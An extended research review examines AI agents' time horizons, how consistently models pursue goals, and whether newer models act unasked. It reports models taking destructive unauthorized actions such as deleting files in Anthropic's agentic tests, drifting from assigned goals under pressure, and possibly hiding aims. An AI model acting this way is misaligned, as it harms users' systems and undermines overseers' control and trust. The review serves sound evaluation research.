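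Models can sometimes complete much longer projects when they can check their own work as they go. In MirrorCode, a coding benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI and METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program that it can run but whose source code it cannot read. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch estimated would take an engineer weeks without AI. That is far beyond the model's 12-hour horizon, but the model could check its copy's behavior against the original program at every step, which is possible in few jobs.

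### How much weight the numbers can bear

METR treats the human completion times behind its curve as exact, though most rest on a handful of attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because it depends on the slope of the line, and an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount only shifts the line up or down. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, if METR's strongest professionals tended to get the hardest tasks,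 the long tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

METR assumes in its formula that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced this straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of short joined pieces, and fitted it to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. The curve is close to straight over most of its length but almost level between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both look the same on METR's chart. The spline also predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better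 than the straight line did, on all 12 measures they tried.

This makes the progress between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models look somewhat less dramatic. It has little effect on the rise since early 2025, which lies above the flat stretch, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the plotted horizons have grown exponentially. But they warn that nobody knows how the curve behaves for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where METR's newest estimates fall.

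Other critics think the tasks are too unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that every task has an automatic scorer, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR concedes most of the first complaint. Its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work, and its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In follow-up work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is low for anything one would want to rely on. METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at a very similar rate, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Claude Mythos Preview's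 horizon is about four hours at 80%, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%.

Marcus also suspects that much recent progress comes from tools such as code interpreters rather than from the models. When METR moved its tests from one scaffold to another, most horizons changed modestly. o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, both well within the margin of error. But both scaffolds supply tools, so the comparison doesn't show how models would do without any. Whether models depend on tools matters less for task autonomy than for Marcus's argument, since an agent that works well only with tools can still work without human help.

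#### Computing budgets

Every test also caps the amount of computing an agent can use on a task, which biases results in the opposite direction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that fixed caps understate the newest models' abilities the most. An older agent that is stuck after an hour will usually still be stuck after ten, while a newer one can use the extra time to make progress. A test that keeps the same cap from year to year will therefore make growth in autonomy look slower than it is.

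METR saw a similar contrast when it gave six models up to $10,000 per run to spend on speeding up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already made highly efficient. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that survived checking, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain. It used these figures to compute an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person give equal value. The horizons fell between $0 and $3,300, so with larger budgets people gave more value than even the best agent, a pattern METR had also seen in earlier tests.

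#### Long tasks or hard tasks?

AI agents could succeed less often on longer tasks for two reasons. An agent might run some risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, so the risk adds up over a long task. Or longer tasks might contain harder problems, which the agent lacks the skill to solve. Only the first reason is specifically about working alone. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of about 65,000 of METR's runs, shows that a horizon curve cannot separate the two explanations, but that repeated runs of the same task can help separate them.

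METR's repeated runs suggest that skill matters a good deal. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, while the simple formula predicts around 60%. Random slips would produce more mixed results, so an agent that always fails the same task is more likely unable to do it.

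They also found that a plain ability score for each model, with no reference to human time, almost exactly reproduces METR's chart once it is put on the same scale. METR's horizons may therefore measure how good a model is at software work, expressed in hours. This makes them a respectable measure of capability but weaker independent evidence about autonomy.

Outside METR's tasks, the time a task takes humans is less closely related to its difficulty for AI, and a time horizon means little where that relationship is weak. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.42 between human time and AI difficulty on 1,676 tasks, and METR found a weak relationship when it tried its time-horizon method on questions about videos.

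### Task lengths in real use

In autumn 2026 OpenAI, and then Google DeepMind, published data on how often agents succeed at jobs that the companies' staff give them. The writer and investor Ramez Naam used these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. Naam calculates that agents can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Estimates derived from METR's chart are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times as long. The gap is also widening, since the task length OpenAI's agents can handle at that success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts.

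Some of the gap arises because the two figures measure task length by different people's time. METR uses the time a task takes people who are new to the code, and by one estimate that Naam cites, an expert on the project might be ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as eight hours could therefore take under an hour for the OpenAI researcher who would otherwise do it. Adjusting for this difference still leaves a gap of a factor of three or four. Naam has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible jobs and for faults in the agents' tools, so these problems cannot easily explain the rest.

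The claim about growth is weaker. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which jobs they hand over as the models improved, according to a 2026 report on the Russian technology site iXBT. People who see an agent succeed at easy three-hour jobs will start giving it difficult three-hour jobs, so its success rate rises less than its ability does.

The choice of 80% makes a large difference as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task. Between March and October they rose from 23% to 46% on jobs needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on jobs needing four to eight. Putting METR's formula through each month's pair of figures, with each band represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons:

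| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| β | 0.69 | 0.46 |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of job lengths those points cover. Still, the calculation shows how Naam can find near-stagnation in a period when success on long jobs more than doubled. As β falls, failures depend less on job length, and an agent that fails one in five short jobs for some other reason has a very short 80% horizon, however well it handles long ones.

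One such reason is the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. An average over such different jobs doesn't show how long an agent can be trusted. Naam's figures are still the better guide for deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a new assignment. Both sets of data show autonomy rising, but at different speeds.

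### Do the two rise together?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a measure of general capability to compare with task autonomy. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item-response theory, a statistical method also used for many school exams, to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. This puts models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

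Naam reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the ECI goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, measured 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At those rates, time horizons should double every 4.3 and 3.7 months respectively, which is close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. The rule comes from METR's own earlier data, which makes the agreement less impressive, but it suggests that task autonomy has risen in step with general capability in 2026. Individual models do stray from the line. Marcus notes that Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon alarmed many people, was not far above the trend on the ECI.

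The comparison of speeds also depends on the units. The August 2026 essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. A five-point gain at the top of the index may be a larger or smaller step than the same gain lower down. This objection does not apply to ranks, so we can still ask whether the models that rank first on ordinary tests also rank first as agents.

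The ability to work alone largely rises with general capability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) showed that scores on simple, non-agentic benchmarks could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents. This evidence dates from when agents could manage only a few minutes' work. But developers had then done far less to train models as agents, so the skill seemed to develop along with general capability.

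Epoch later compared benchmarks across many subjects. Pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, had a median correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for pairs from different categories. At a correlation of 0.68, a model's score on one benchmark accounts for a little under half (0.46) of the variation in scores on the other. If coding, mathematics and agentic work were separate abilities, the drop from 0.79 to 0.68 should be much larger.

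Epoch also ran a principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted combination of test scores on which models differ most. The second is the combination that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first.

The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and models that scored high on it were good at nearly everything. The second was weak but interpretable. It separated models that were good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at mathematics and vision from models with the opposite profile. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out at the agentic end. So two models of equal general capability can differ in task autonomy, although the difference is fairly small among models on the market.

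#### Why old models inflate the correlations

These correlations overstate the connection because the models come from different years. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 16 because both increase with age, but tall ten-year-olds know few more words than short ones. AI models have likewise improved at almost everything over time, through more computing, more data and better methods, so any two skills that improved over the same years will be correlated.

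Improvement from year to year can produce a strong correlation between tests by itself. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the average for its release year plus the model's own deviation, and the deviations on the two tests are unrelated. If the variance of the yearly averages is twice that of the deviations, the correlation between the tests is 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. This is almost exactly Epoch's figure for benchmarks in different categories, even though in this example the two scores are unrelated among models released in the same year.

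The real connection is surely stronger than that, but a correlation over many years can't show how much stronger. The same caution applies to the study by Ruan and colleagues, which included models ranging from small and weak to the best of the time. A fairer test would compare models released in the same few months at similar cost. The results would be noisier because these models would vary less, but the test would measure the connection itself. The second component is a step in this direction because it captures the differences that remain after general improvement is removed.

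#### The "agency overhang"

Some writers on AI safety expected autonomy to lag behind capability and then catch up abruptly. They called the lag an "agency overhang". The chatbots of 2023 had broad knowledge but could not carry out long tasks. These writers thought a small addition, perhaps just a better scaffold, might let them use that knowledge to act independently.

Scaffolds alone did not produce the predicted leap. When METR retested the November 2023 version of GPT-4 with newer software and tasks, its horizon was still only 3.6 minutes. Training did more. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached about 40 minutes in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o, whose horizon was five or six minutes. Most of that gain falls between 2 and 30 minutes, where, on Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so it is less of a leap than it looks. Going from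 there to a working week took nearly two more years and many models. As predicted, later training put abilities that chat models already had to use in longer work, but this did not happen all at once.

### One ability, or many separate purchases?

Epoch offers two explanations for why a single component dominates. On what it calls the *deep* reading, models have one underlying ability that produces their skill at mathematics, coding and agentic work. On the *contingent* reading, scores rise together even if models have no such ability, because developers want to do well on every kind of test and pay for the data and training each one needs in the same years.

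The two readings differ on whether a company can leave out agentic skill. If the deep reading is correct, a company that builds a model much better at mathematics will also have built a better agent, whether it wanted one or not. It could refuse to give the model tools or permission to act, but anyone who supplied them could still use the ability. If the contingent reading is correct, skill at long tasks is a separate expense. A company could choose not to fund it and still have a model that was excellent at mathematics or chemistry but went off track after an hour of working alone.

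Several findings favour the contingent reading. The second component shows that developers with different priorities produce models with different strengths. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their effort and a program can check the answers. It found no such acceleration on WeirdML, a test without external tools that recent training has not focused on, although the data are too sparse to rule one out. The weak results on METR's judgement tasks also fit this reading, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply to tasks that can't be scored automatically.

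Some evidence also supports the deep reading. It is the simplest explanation for why tests with no agentic element could predict agentic scores in 2024. METR has also found similar exponential growth in fields other than software, though from very different starting levels. And long tasks depend largely on ordinary skills that a better model can apply to any job, such as reading an error message correctly or noticing that a plan won't work. A developer that skipped specialised agentic training to save money would probably still see some growth in task autonomy.

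General skill therefore probably accounts for a good part of task autonomy, and targeted training for the rest. Benchmark scores from existing models can't determine the proportions, because nearly all of the leading developers now train their models for agentic work. The scores reflect the trend among systems that companies chose to release, and are weak evidence of how little autonomy a very capable system could have. To estimate the proportions, researchers would need to build two models with the same data and computing budget, give only one of them practice at long tasks, and compare their time horizons.

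## Do more capable models pursue goals more consistently?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are more coherent, meaning that one stable set of aims guides what they do. Time horizons reveal little about this, because a model could finish a week's work alone without having such a set of aims. As models become more capable, their choices between described outcomes fit a single ranking better, and recent models keep to an assigned goal under pressure that made an older model stray from it. But their mistakes on hard problems do not become more systematic, and in some model families the largest model is not the most consistent.

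### Fitting a scale of value to a model's choices

The best-known evidence that coherence rises with capability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed these in pairs to 23 language models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the two options.

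They then looked for a single scale of value that could explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome gets an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency from one answer to the next. The chance that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. If a kayak's average value is 1 higher than a horse's and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the kayak 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the values until the predictions match the model's choices as closely as possible, and the researchers check the result against choices they left out of the fitting. If the model had chosen at random, no set of values would predict the remaining choices.

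The fit improved steadily with models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Circular preferences also became rarer. A model has a circular preference if it picks the kayak over the horse, the horse over $10 and $10 over the kayak. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models' choices were circular in under 1% of them.

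More capable models also valued gambles more consistently, placing a value on a 50% chance of $100 that was closer to halfway between their values for $100 and for nothing. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. These are signs of an agent that maximises expected utility, and some theorists argue that any sufficiently capable agent must come to resemble one.

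Part of the rise in consistency may come from models understanding the outcomes better. A model can't rank a 2% increase in interest rates consistently unless it understands what the increase would do, and misunderstandings look like inconsistent preferences. The rankings also became more alike as models became more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably due to overlapping training text. Human writing already contains a fairly consistent ranking of money, health and disasters, so a model that reproduces this ranking more accurately will look more coherent, whether or not it has aims of its own.

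Mazeika and colleagues tested a common objection to such surveys, that a language model's answers depend on how the question is worded. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the questions. The fitted values stayed highly correlated throughout, but the paper reports these checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

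The order of the options can change the model's choice. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. Yet it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and they count such cases as ties, which greatly improves the fit. The car example supports them, because GPT-4o defaulted to "A" only for the middle amount, where a close call is most likely. But smaller models show order effects more often, so some of the measured rise in decisiveness with scale is a decline in this habit.

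### Do the preferences extend to new cases?

Researchers can often fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, so a harder test is whether the preferences carry over to altered versions of the same outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* set into ladders of seven versions each, ordered from worst to best. A ladder about receiving a generator, for instance, would run from a very poor generator to an excellent one. An AI model wrote the ladders, human reviewers and a second model checked them, and 100 of the 146 passed.

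The researchers compared every rung with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. As the rungs get better, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose them over the same outside statement. For example, a curve with choice rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90% across seven rungs would fail because it dips at the fifth. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these curves passed. But when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

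This is the share of curves that passed for the models tested both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence on this test does not rise steadily with model size. The mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed on 60.0% of curves, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did even with reasoning.

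The test is strict, since a single small dip fails the whole curve. With six steps between seven rungs, a pass rate of 59.5% could mean that each step goes the right way about 92% of the time. The rungs also predicted choices that the researchers had held back, so the preferences mostly point in the right direction. But a flat curve passes, so a model that always picks the ladder statement, however bad the rung, never fails. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also notably flat curves, and only 58% of them had a statistically clear upward trend when reasoning was on. For all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate but made clear upward trends less common. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from more all-or-nothing choices.

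The low pass rates are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that circular preferences are very rare. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ widely in value, as a kayak and an asteroid impact do, so even a noisy ranking puts them in order. Neighbouring rungs of a ladder are close in value, so the same amount of noise produces many more contradictions.

Models also struggle to be consistent about exact amounts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's dollar valuations fit one stable utility function. If a model values one offer at $50 and another at $30, the compensation it states for taking the worse one should be $20. The models' answers do not fit this pattern.

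### Do the preferences guide behaviour?

The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found would be alarming if models acted on them. GPT-4o's choices implied, for example, that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect how well a model works. They first repeated the survey with seven newer models and again found a close fit, predicting 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so by 2026 this measure had little room left to rise. Model size made little difference. The fit was 93.6% for the small Qwen3.5 9B and 93.4% for the far larger DeepSeek V3.2.

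The researchers then had each model write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking. AI judges compared an entry written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6%), so there was no sign that the models tried harder for outcomes they preferred.

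The models could adjust the quality of their work. Entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the model to do its best, but 40.5% when winning would fund something plainly harmful. The missing effect therefore shows that a consistent ranking of statements is weak evidence about what a model will work towards. It doesn't prove that the preferences are meaningless, because developers train models to behave like a good translator, who does not do worse work for a client whose favourite charity seems second-rate.

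### The hot mess conjecture

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He supported this with a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The ones judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent. This is weak evidence, because an organisation does far more things than an ant and so has more chances to contradict itself.

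Under the conjecture, intelligent systems can still be effective. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a forum post, reports Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that the capability an entity brings to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that rule, a system whose capability doubles while the coherent fraction falls from 50% to 30% becomes 20% more effective.

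Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, tested the idea by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and looking at how they failed. If the right answer is B and the model answers C every time, its error is all *bias*, the same mistake each time. If it answers A, C and D on different attempts, much of its error is *variance*, a different mistake each time. The two add up to the total:

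error = bias² + variance

The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.09 and a variance of 0.03. Its total error is 0.12, so its incoherence is 0.03 / 0.12, or 25%. A larger model with a bias² of 0.02 and the same variance has a total error of 0.05, so its incoherence is 0.03 / 0.05, or 60%. The larger model is no more erratic than the small one, and its incoherence is higher only because its bias is lower.

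For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this formula that compares probabilities, and they found the same patterns with two alternatives. The tasks included MMLU, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, in several sizes up to 32 billion parameters (connection strengths).

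#### Size and difficulty

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard MMLU questions. As size increased, the incoherent share of their errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained models of increasing size to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so their ability to aim for the lowest point improved faster than their ability to move towards it consistently.

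#### Length of reasoning

Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning on every task. Long reasoning usually means the question is hard, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was clearly more incoherent than the shorter half, although accuracy was about the same.

Confusion, rather than reasoning itself, may explain why longer attempts are less coherent. A confused model may both reason for longer and answer erratically. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that extra thinking does little harm in itself, and that long reasoning is mostly a sign of difficulty.

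Averaging several answers to the same question helped more. It reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. For the larger model in the example above, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.03 to 0.003 and the incoherent share from 60% to 13%. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file cannot average its actions this way.

#### What the incoherent share leaves out

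Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Several critics think this goes too far. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that the paper measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever errs, yet it counts as almost entirely "incoherent". A rock counts as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the single number combines failures that have different causes and remedies.

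The point about amounts is right. In the example, the aim of answering correctly explains the larger model's answers better than the smaller model's, so the larger model is more coherent in the sense that matters here. The incoherent share can rise even as a model pursues the goal more steadily.

The tasks also had correct answers, and the researchers believe that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They acknowledge that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve, because more capable models would be better at doing what was rewarded. RobertM adds that the study largely assumes away the possibility of a model hiding its aims. The results are good evidence about honest mistakes on hard problems, but weak evidence about whether a model has an unwanted goal.

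### Keeping to one goal over a long run

An agent that works for days has to keep to its goal despite distractions. Sharma, Rao and colleagues made an early attempt to measure something similar in *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (2023). They had pairs of models design a chair together over six turns of conversation, and scored from 0 to 2 how clearly each model stated its preferences and how firmly it kept to them. GPT-4 had the highest overall agency score, 1.11, while the three Llama 2 models scored just under 1. Between the 7 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, the score for stating preferences rose from 1.07 to 1.25, but the score for keeping to them fell from 1.91 to 1.78. These differences are small, and the automatic scorer often disagreed with human labels, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

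Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt set one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and each stock served only one of the two. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score is how far this pressure reduced the share of money invested in stocks that served the assigned goal, so a model that put 80% into those stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

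When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted by more than 0.9, while the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini drifted by 0.5 to 0.6. When the goal was to cut emissions, all four drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. The emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. A model that gives up profit to cut emissions may therefore be following its trained aims quite consistently, rather than the goal in the prompt.

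The researchers also told the models to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The most capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best. In 240 runs, it never bought the wrong stocks after switching back, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, which filled over 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Models were generally worse at selling the wrong stocks they already held than at no longer buying them.

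Models seem to drift mainly because they copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead filled the conversation with examples of the model replying in nonsense, drift increased with the number of examples. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

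#### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a stricter prompt. GPT-4o mini still drifted under pressure, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters.

Most of the newer models lost this steadiness when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered reliably. In the hardest version, which had a long first phase and a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did. This matters because agents increasingly continue work that other agents began.

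In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the prompt from profit to emissions halfway through. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. Sticking to the old goal is a failure to follow instructions, but it is also a kind of persistence. Persistence and obedience to the current instruction can therefore conflict, and a drift score measures only one of them.

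#### Behaviour and internal plans

Arghal and colleagues studied how GPT-OSS-20B crosses a grid to a goal square, and tested whether it behaved consistently in equivalent situations. They rotated and mirrored the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes did not significantly affect the model's performance, as one would expect if the goal were guiding its moves. The model also succeeded every time it had to make a detour to fetch a key and open a door.

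The model collected useless keys even more often, in 67.3% of runs, when they lay on one of two equally short routes. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs when the key was present, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without the key.

The researchers also tried to read the model's plans from its internal activity. They could predict its next move 41.5% of the time before it reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterward. They could predict its first five moves at most 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. The model's internal activity seems to contain some information about the route ahead, but reasoning mostly makes the next move easier to predict. An agent that works like this could behave consistently without a long plan, by working out each move toward the same goal as it goes. The study tested one model on one kind of task, so it can't show whether this changes with capability.

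### Why the findings differ

Studies of language models measure different kinds of consistency, in choices between statements, errors on tasks and steadiness under pressure. A model's score on one of these doesn't determine its score on another. For example, a chess player can prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing in every game, make a different mistake in each one, and never let the crowd distract them. This player would look coherent in a survey of preferences, erratic in an analysis of mistakes, and steady in a test of distraction.

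The methods also treat randomness differently. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question repeatedly and combine the answers, which averages out much of the variation between attempts. Hägele and colleagues count that variation as incoherence. A larger model could therefore have more consistent average preferences even as incoherence accounts for a larger share of its errors on hard questions.

### Model size or training?

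Newer models are usually larger than older ones and have also had more reinforcement learning, so comparing generations can't separate the effects of size and reinforcement learning. Comparing different sizes within a model family isolates the effect of size better. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest, size had no steady effect on GPT-5.4's preferences, and larger Llama 2 models were slightly less persistent. The rise that Mazeika and colleagues found did not depend on training in long reasoning, because their 23 models were ordinary chat models from before such training was common. But all 23 had some training after pre-training, and they differed in data and age as well as size.

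Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, so comparing models with reasoning on and off partly shows the effect of that training. On the ladder test, reasoning added 17 to 33 percentage points for the GPT-5.4 models, but only 4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 lost 9. Ajayi and colleagues conclude from the GPT-5.4 results that reasoning matters more than size, which seems true of that family but not clearly of models in general. In the investment fund, reasoning versions resisted inherited drift better than standard ones, by amounts that varied between families. These comparisons show the effect of using trained reasoning, but not how the training changed the models' behaviour when reasoning is off.

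Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require testing the same model before and after it. The closest case is GLM-4.5, whose base model passed on 10.1% of the ladder curves, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. However, the two were scored differently. The base model's curves came from its exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure, while the finished model's came from repeated choices, which produced many ties. The base model's curves were very close to steadily rising, slightly closer than the finished model's. The comparison also covers everything GLM's developers did after pre-training, not only reinforcement learning.

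None of these studies includes models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. If reinforcement learning makes models hold to a goal, coherence may have risen since these studies in ways their results would not predict. Researchers could check this by running the ladder and investment tests on saved copies of one model from successive stages of its training, scoring each copy the same way.

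## Do newer models act unasked more often, and are they given more freedom?

Newer models mostly take fewer unrequested actions than older ones, at least in the tests that Anthropic repeats from one model to the next, while people are giving AI agents more freedom. These trends can differ because how a model tends to act is separate from how much people allow it to do. An agent can also keep to its goal for weeks and still delete someone else's files along the way, so a model's steadier pursuit of a goal doesn't show that it takes fewer unrequested actions.

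### Tests of unrequested action

Developers publish a system card, a report of test results, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed assessment of unwanted behaviour. Later cards test older models alongside the new one, so readers can compare generations within a single card, but not across cards, because Anthropic changes the scenarios and the AI judge between them.

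Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a model takes over a half-finished job on a simulated company's computers. Time is short, nobody can answer questions, and the job is hard to finish without side effects. A model fails if it does something destructive without authorisation or gives up without looking for a safe solution. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of cases and gave up too early in another 0.5%. The combined figure for Opus 4.5, about five months older, was 25.0%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web page that collects the card's results. That figure includes giving up, so it overstates how often Opus 4.5 was destructive.

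A second test used real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic cut each session off just before that step and let a model choose what to do next. The rates of destructive action are high because every session was one in which a model had originally acted destructively. The gap between models also varied a good deal depending on whose sessions Anthropic used.

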